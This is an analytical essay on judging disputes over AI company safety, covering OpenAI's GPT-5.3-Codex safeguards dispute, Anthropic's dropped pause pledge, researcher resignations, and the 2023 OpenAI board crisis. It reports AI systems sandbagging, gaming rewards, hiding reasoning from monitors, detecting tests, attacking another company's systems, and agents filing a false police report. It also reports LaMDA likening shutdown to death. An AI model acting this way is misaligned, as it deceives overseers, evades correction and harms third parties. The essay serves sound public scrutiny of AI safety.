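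The claim that the testing period was short is well supported, and OpenAI hasn't denied it in the replies reported here. There is much less evidence for the claim that Altman intervened. It remains unknown whether the tests were good enough, because a practised team might finish in a week work that would take an unprepared team more than a month.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a table

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, the California law that requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident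 in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The version to check is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In a table, OpenAI lists the ability that triggers each level, the associated risk, and the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition mentioned. In the risk column, however, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitors could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

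OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only if the model has both abilities. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, said the company had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous on this point and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

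OpenAI's reading has some support. If a model can't cause a harm without autonomy, there is little point in guarding against that harm in a model that lacks autonomy. A second table in the framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model that is High in any category has long-range autonomy. For cybersecurity, that entry would be redundant if every High model already needed the safeguards.

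The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better, though the text isn't as clear as Calvin claims. OpenAI put other conditions, such as "before external deployment", in the safeguards column, but it put no condition about autonomy there. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient. This suggests the company should assess autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, rather than use it to decide that the requirement doesn't apply.

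If OpenAI's reading is right, it matters whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The spokesperson said that the model hadn't shown it in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for the ability, and the other results in the card are mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. However, it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

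OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the High label because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to treat the model as autonomous, and the dispute over the wording wouldn't have mattered.

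If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI's own account comes close to proving a breach. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for about five months, but only after the fact, and it says in the system card that this monitoring didn't protect against harm well enough for the safeguards report in question. The main fact still missing is whether its internal use was "large-scale". The rule is about that internal use, although much of the public argument has been about the model's release.

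Most of the evidence in this case is public, and the two sides mainly disagree about what the rule means. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules", which implies intent that the documents don't establish. People at OpenAI may have believed that the rule had always meant what they said it meant. Drafts and messages from early 2025 would be good evidence of what they believed, particularly if staff had discussed the condition before they had a model that would benefit from it.

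The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public ruling on the charge. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which now serves as its framework under Californian law, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anyone checking a later release has to read both documents, but the newer one doesn't show what OpenAI was obliged to do in February.

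### Why vague promises are hard to break

Most commitments are less specific than the computing promise, which gave a percentage, or the GPT-5.3-Codex rule, which named a safeguard, so they are harder for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The paper found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept.

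These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, and a careful company could have a poor document. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules. But the finding about wording doesn't depend on the benchmark. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and then doesn't pause, its records may look much the same whether it kept the promise or broke it, so even full access to them might barely change an outsider's opinion.

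Vague wording can be honest, since a company may not yet know which test will work in a year. But a law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's critics could make a detailed case about GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had named a safeguard and a level at which it applied. If it had written only that it would "consider appropriate measures", they would have had almost nothing to check. Outsiders who criticise a company for breaking a promise should therefore also check whether its competitors made a similar one.

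A company can reduce the problem without predicting the future by saying who will decide, by what date, and what it will publish afterwards. For the computing promise, a yearly figure for chip hours and a fixed base would have been enough. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

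### Breaches and dangers

Even a proven breach doesn't show that anyone was in danger. If OpenAI should have applied the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, that was a safety failure, but the model may still have posed little risk. Apollo Research, which tested a nearly final version for OpenAI, found that it rarely deceived people, though it sometimes underperformed on purpose and was very capable at sabotage when instructed to attempt it. Likewise, a shortage of compute for research on future systems didn't make any model people were using in 2024 more dangerous. Any harm would come later, because nobody did the research in time.

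Something can also be dangerous without breaking a company's rules. The pictures Jones found could upset a child, but they fell far short of the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. Rules can also miss dangers when they depend on a label the company assigns. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Calvin and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models' abilities seemed to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI first applied that label after the attack, to its upcoming model Astra. Either the critics were right and OpenAI failed to recognize that its strictest rules applied, or OpenAI was right and those rules didn't cover models that broke into another company's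 systems.

State law may have had a similar gap. KQED reported that the attack may not have broken any California rule, although Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the same act by a foreign state would be cyber-espionage and probably a federal crime. The attorney general's lawsuit may show whether a court agrees. Whatever the court decides, an outsider who looked only for broken rules could have missed the attack.

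## Disagreements about risk and values

Two sides can accept the same facts about a company and still disagree about risk or values. They disagree about risk if they expect different results from those facts, and about values if they expect the same results but disagree on which are acceptable. Most disputes are partly about both.

An outsider can use three tests to find out how much of a complaint is disagreement:

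1. The rule test: would the complaint remain if the company kept every rule it has? If so, proof that the company complied won't answer it.
2. The competitor test: does the complaint apply equally to every competitor? If so, it is about the technology or the industry, and says little about this company.
3. The evidence test: what observation would change either side's mind? If someone can name one, part of the dispute is factual and people can investigate it. If nobody can, the dispute is probably about values.

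A complaint can pass the rule and competitor tests and still report a safety failure. Suppose no company's monitors can stop a runaway agent and no rule requires them to. The complaint would apply to every company, even one that followed every rule, but the fault would be real and anyone with the logs could confirm it. The evidence test is therefore the most important.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

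On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI didn't grasp what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic did, in his view, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

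Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owns equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. So he did not report a safety failure at Anthropic, although many people who shared his posts may have thought he had.

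Two colleagues who stayed at the company supported part of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more concerned the more senior they were (Nolan quotes both men).

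The table separates Coxon's factual claims from his forecasts and judgements.

| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact about beliefs | Hubinger and Marks confirmed the belief, but Hubinger gave a longer period |
| Senior people sound calmer in public than in private | Fact about conversations | Mostly his word, with some support from Marks |
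| Many at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes | Fact about beliefs | His word, after more than two years there |
| Models know when people are testing them | Fact about systems | Test results could show how often |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | None yet that settles it |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Forecast | None yet that settles it |
| Joining the race is a "hubristic gamble" | Value judgement, resting partly on the forecasts | Not a matter that evidence alone can settle |

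Hubinger's support was narrower than it looked. Claiming danger by 2030 is different from claiming it by 2036, and Hubinger gave no figure for 2030. He was also confirming what people at Anthropic believe, which he is very well placed to know. His agreement is much weaker evidence for the forecast itself, because he and Coxon worked at the same company and had presumably heard the same arguments.

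Coxon's complaint is a disagreement under the rule test, because he named no rule that Anthropic had broken and his objection would still apply if the company followed every rule. The competitor test gives a mixed result. He wrote that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that does most tasks better than humans, which applies to every company, but his remark about attitudes at OpenAI applies only to OpenAI. A confidential staff survey could check that remark.

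The evidence test shows that the two sides are closer than the headlines implied. Coxon objected to training a superintelligent system without "a rigorous understanding of its mind", so a reliable way to read a model's intentions ought to weaken his objection. Anthropic's reason for racing is that its rivals would be less careful, so a verified agreement among them to slow down ought to weaken that reason. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US companies more likely. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to jointly pace their releases. Others doubt that such an agreement could hold. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Whether rivals would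 keep an agreement is a factual question, and a small trial of inspections would give some evidence on it. The two sides would still disagree about what a company should do while there is no agreement.

### Whether anyone can check the forecast

Many critics objected that forecasts like Coxon's can't be verified. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that AI researchers assign probabilities to things without having a framework for doing so. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, and defends Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked there. But Marcus argues that AI researchers have no special knowledge of how the wider world works, and that nobody in their camp has convincingly explained how a superintelligence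 that wanted to kill everyone would do it.

The usual reply is that a weak chess player can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without predicting his moves. This shows that a forecast can be reasonable without a detailed story. But she bases her prediction on the records of many earlier games, and there are no earlier contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that the forecast about superintelligence is reasonable.

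Surveys don't fill the gap either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's 10 percent is far more pessimistic because it covers only a decade. The survey set no deadline, so a researcher who answered 10 percent may have been thinking of the next several centuries. Only about one in six of the researchers invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to do so.

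An outsider can still learn something by asking both sides to predict events that will happen, or fail to happen, much sooner. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 70 percent chance that within a year some company will catch a released model hiding a dangerous ability from its testers, and a sceptic gives 20 percent. An outsider who finds them equally credible should, if it happens, raise her confidence in the worried researcher to

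$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.2}\approx 0.78,$$

and if it doesn't, lower it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or about 0.27. That is a far larger change than she would get from waiting to see whether a disaster happens this year. These predictions test the two people's understanding of today's models, which bears on extinction only indirectly, but it is better than having no test at all. Coxon, Hubinger and their critics could all have attached such predictions to what they wrote. In the passages that the press quoted, none of them did.

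The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, didn't address the forecast's details. 杨, in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, reports that he called the warning a "doom loop" and attributed it to fear of data centres and fear of change. He said that free markets, cooperation across the industry and contact with the government could reduce any harm. His department had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and was in a legal fight with the company at the time, so he had a motive to play down what its staff said, though that doesn't make him wrong. His claim about fear is a guess about other people's minds, and he offered no evidence in the quoted remarks that markets can deal with a danger of this kind.

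### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported divisions over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing unnamed sources who described two technical problems. First, the companies reward models for passing tests, and capable models learn to get the reward by breaking the rules. Second, some unreleased models hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that, according to the sources, controlling these systems during testing had been difficult and at times impossible.

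These are factual claims that, if true, describe safety failures. Comparing records of the models' reasoning with what the models did would show how often an explanation was false. People at the companies disagree about how to respond. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders think the problems can be fixed while others want training to stop, and that they also debate whether to keep future models for internal use only. Two people can agree on what the logs show and still reach opposite conclusions about what to do, because one thinks a fix is near and the other thinks it is ten years away.

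Some accounts of the report describe a conflict between researchers and management. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* says rank-and-file researchers and executives are split over the pace of development. According to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються, що нові моделі ШІ можуть стати надто*, several employees told Axios that executives were losing their sense of how large the risk was. This seems to conflict with Marks's statement that concern rises with seniority, though he may have meant senior researchers rather than executives, or Anthropic may differ from OpenAI. Because the sources are unnamed and come from two companies, an outsider can't tell how many people at each company said this.

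An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back a model even when doing so was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. As reported, neither reply contradicts the claims about hidden reasoning. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK points out that Axios gave no response from executives on this. The fear is a prediction about how people will behave under pressure, and the delayed training run is some evidence against it in Anthropic's case. But delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a whole generation of models, so it doesn't show what the company would do then.

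### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, which said it would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Critics called the change a safety failure, but it was in itself lawful, because California's law on frontier AI lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

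Anthropic argues that a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that halting the company's training wouldn't help anyone while competitors moved ahead. On this view, if the careful companies stop, the least careful will build the most powerful models, and the careful ones won't have such models to test their safety methods on.

The critics reply that the companies partly caused the competition. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the race and argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He says that they all give in to the incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. A promise to pause is valuable because it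 binds the company when pausing is expensive, so a promise the company can withdraw at that point commits it to very little.

Whether it is safer to pause alone or to keep going depends on how much one more competitor makes everybody hurry. Suppose that if Anthropic pauses, a rival builds superintelligence first, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If Anthropic continues, it gets there first half the time, and its greater care brings the risk in those cases down to 10 percent. The overall risk is then

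$$0.5\times 10\% + 0.5\times 20\% = 15\%,$$

so continuing is safer. But suppose the tighter race makes both companies rush and adds 8 percentage points to each risk. The total becomes 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 28% = 23 percent, and pausing is safer. The break-even point is 5 points. These numbers are made up, but they show what Anthropic and its critics would have to measure. Evidence on whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival's release would help.

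Openly withdrawing a safety promise is different from breaking it, if the condition for keeping it hasn't yet arisen. An outsider should therefore ask whether, in February 2026, any Anthropic model already met the old condition for a pause. If one did, the company changed the rule to avoid obeying it, which is very close to a breach. Otherwise, the dispute is a disagreement about policy. The competitor test only partly supports calling it a policy disagreement. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so Anthropic isn't alone in worrying about competition. But Anthropic had made an unusually clear promise, and some people may have taken jobs there or trusted the company because of it.

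Anthropic is still willing to pause work when it thinks it should, even though it dropped the pledge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Nolan reports that it later took steps to pause some training while it investigated its models' unauthorised actions. But without the pledge, outsiders have lost a fixed condition they could have used to argue that Anthropic should have paused earlier.

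### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Some disagreements are about what a word means and what evidence would show that it applies. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot system LaMDA for hate speech, told the Washington Post that it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings and experiences. He published a transcript in which LaMDA described itself as a person and compared being switched off to dying, and he argued that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google's spokesperson said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him that July. Whether Google treated him fairly is a separate question from whether he was right about LaMDA.

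Both sides had the same model, and neither seriously disputed what it had written. Lemoine had joined several conversations together and edited some of his own questions, but he said he had left LaMDA's answers alone. Google had trained LaMDA on a huge amount of human writing and dialogue, in which people often describe their feelings, so LaMDA would probably claim to have feelings whether or not it had any. Such claims are therefore very weak evidence of feelings, and publishing many more transcripts would not have given an outsider much more reason to believe Lemoine.

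His complaint passes the rule test, since Google had no rule about the consent of chatbots, and the competitor test, since other companies had similar systems. On the evidence test, neither he nor Google publicly described a result that would have changed their minds. People could still make progress on the question. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that each of several scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine, and judged that no AI system of that time was a strong candidate for consciousness. People who accept one of those theories can at least look inside a model for the features it requires, though people who reject all of them won't accept the list.

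### The Challenger launch

Even if an executive shows that a complaint is only a disagreement, that is not a reason to carry on, though the executive may treat it as one. The best-known example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through.

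On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in a conference call with NASA. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C), while the coldest on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C). That flight had shown the worst leak of soot past a seal. In 1985, Thiokol had tested how quickly an O-ring sprang back after being squeezed. At 75°F it lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

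NASA's managers replied that the data were inconclusive, a fair criticism of what they had seen. A flight at 75°F had also leaked, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company changed its recommendation.

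By the rule test this was a disagreement. Neither side thought the launch would break an established temperature rule for the O-rings, and both had the same charts. The evidence test gives a very different picture. The charts left out the flights on which the O-rings had come back undamaged. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put those flights in and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

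$$\binom{7}{4}\bigg/\binom{24}{4}=\frac{35}{10{,}626},$$

or about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the case, because the commission drew the line at 63°F after seeing the results. Still, NASA and Thiokol already had the records, and somebody could have made the comparison that night. What looked like a difference in judgement contained a factual question with an answer in the files.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found some in 1981, they studied it, decided that the margin was still adequate and flew again, and they did the same when worse damage appeared. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and went through formal review, and Vaughan rejected the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The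 engineers who objected to the launch in 1986 had taken part in many of the earlier decisions. Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a result outside the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

Her account is a reason to be careful with two common defences, that the company followed its process and that it was open about the problem. NASA largely followed its process, and its staff had recorded and reviewed the damage. An outsider can look for the same pattern by comparing a company's documents over several years to see whether it now accepts something it once called a warning sign. Coxon may have noticed a case of this. He told Axios that models' ability to detect when people are testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of working with them.

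The Challenger disaster doesn't show that objectors are usually right. People remember it because the shuttle exploded, and they rarely hear about engineers who objected to flights that went well. The engineers' request was also easy to meet, because NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Stopping all training of new models would be far more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence. A closer parallel would be an engineer who asks to delay one training run for a few days until somebody checks a monitor. "We disagree about the risk" is a poor answer to that request, especially when the check would show who is right.

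### Executives' warnings as admissions

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November 2026, asking a court to block the development of AI models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. CBS News reported that the companies did not immediately respond. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups quote years of warnings by the companies' leaders, say the leaders "are not wrong", and argue that the companies therefore know they can't reliably control what they build.

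Many of these warnings are probably admissions in a narrow legal sense, because a California court can generally hear a party's own statements as evidence against it, whether or not the speaker meant to confess anything. The statements are good evidence that executives believed there was a danger, and knowledge of a danger can matter in court. But they are weak evidence of how large the danger is, because a chief executive's forecast has the same faults as Coxon's.

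The quotations also vary widely in value. Sam Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, so it can't describe any OpenAI product. Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. The most recent quotation comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, amended two days before the suit. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. A company can be liable for misleading investors, so it has to take such a statement seriously. But for the same reason, lawyers fill prospectuses with everything that might go wrong, and Anthropic doesn't say in the passage the groups quote how likely the incident is.

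Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would be more useful to the groups than any of these, because it concerns the present state of the company's work in the field he leads. Under California's rules of evidence, however, an employee's words usually count as the company's own only if the company authorised him to speak for it. An outsider who isn't bound by those rules can give his statement full weight.

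It also matters whether a warning goes against the speaker's interests. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics think such warnings are meant to make the companies' products seem all-powerful, and Marcus thinks they attract investors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder in 2025 of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere, and the support from Hubinger and Marks makes that more likely. But if a warning may also help a company, outsiders shouldn't treat it as an admission against the speaker's interest.

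A practical reason not to read too much into these statements is that if every warning becomes a ground for liability, executives will stop giving warnings, and outsiders will lose one of their few sources on what the companies think. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation. Legislators should want him to keep saying so. But a company that asks the public to take its warnings seriously has no grounds to object when people ask what it is doing about them.

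The groups have better evidence in the incidents they list. They say that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. The organisations concerned can confirm or deny that these events happened, regardless of anyone's views on whether AI could end the world.

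## Internal politics and the OpenAI board dispute

When people inside an AI company disagree about risk, the side that wins usually gains power as well. Anyone who can delay a release also controls when the company earns money from it. Computing power reserved for safety research isn't available to the team building the next product, and a manager who takes over the safety staff gets a bigger department. People can want these things because they care about safety, their careers, or both, and they would ask for much the same in each case.

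Complaints are ambiguous in the same way. An executive who keeps an honest record of skipped safety reviews is behaving conscientiously, but the record is also useful to anyone who wants the chief executive's job. As with a fired engineer's log, that usefulness doesn't make the entries false, though a rival may have left out entries that favour the chief executive.

OpenAI's founders were already arguing about control in its early years, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Altman testified that he resisted Musk's attempts to gain control because no single person should control human-level AI, however good their intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control after his death, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.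 Musk told the same court that he was the one defending OpenAI's original safety mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Each man's safety argument also supported his own claim to run the company.

### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. The four directors who did this were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, which hindered its ability to do its job. The board gave no examples and didn't claim that any model was dangerous. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

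Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, joined him. The letter is poor evidence of whether Altman had been candid with the board. Few signers could have known what he told the directors, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed.

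### What Sutskever and Murati supplied

Sutskever described his part in the dispute under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

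Sutskever sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Conspirators would act this way, but so would employees reporting a boss who could fire them, so the secrecy doesn't help an outsider much in telling the two apart.

Most or all of the screenshots Sutskever used as evidence came from Murati. He also wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it or spoke to several other people named in the memo, explaining that "it didn't occur to me". An outsider who treats Sutskever and Murati as independent witnesses would therefore count much of the same testimony twice.

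Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of one episode. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he was a party to that dispute and complained in the memo that Altman had undermined him.

The allegation most closely related to safety involves GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI launched that November, and the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed models before release. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the panel. When she checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". If Altman knowingly misreported what the lawyers had said, he was trying to avoid a safety check. But he may have misunderstood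 Kwon. Messages between the two men from that time would be the best evidence of which happened.

Sutskever can't settle the question. He testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to, although in 2023 he had thought he knew. He said no new facts had changed his view since then, but he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

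Murati said that her issue was "about Sam creating chaos", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*; she didn't present it as a warning about safety. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she also called him deceptive at times. She and Sutskever both ended up supporting his return, citing the danger to the company. They could want to save OpenAI and still think that Altman had been dishonest, so supporting his return didn't mean taking back what they had said about him.

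### Toner's allegations and the replies

Toner said little in public about the board's reasons until May 2024. She and McCauley then argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Later that month, she told the TED AI Show, a podcast, that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working.

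Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told the board that the safety panel had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one. This allegation is much easier to check than a charge of general dishonesty, because the board's minutes should show what Altman said and the panel's records should show what it had approved by that date.

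Altman said at a conference in Geneva that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Taylor, by then chair of the board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed to an outside review, which had found that the board didn't remove Altman over safety. Taylor and Summers wrote in the Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their account is useful evidence about how Altman treated the new board, but it can't show what he told the old one, and he had an obvious reason to be careful after losing his job over the same issue.

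### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, commissioned the outside review. Taylor wrote in an update on 8 December 2023 that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). Both directors had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in the review finding that his return was justified. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

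WilmerHale examined the events around the removal, the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and other issues that the lawyers identified themselves. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, in which it reported the following:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his removal.
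- The directors did not act out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its decision and reasons.
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

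OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the investigation report. OpenAI's summary includes no account of individual allegations and no finding on whether Altman had told the board anything false. The phrase "did not mandate removal" leaves this unclear, because it could describe a chief executive who had done nothing wrong or one whose misconduct allowed the board to dismiss him but didn't require it.

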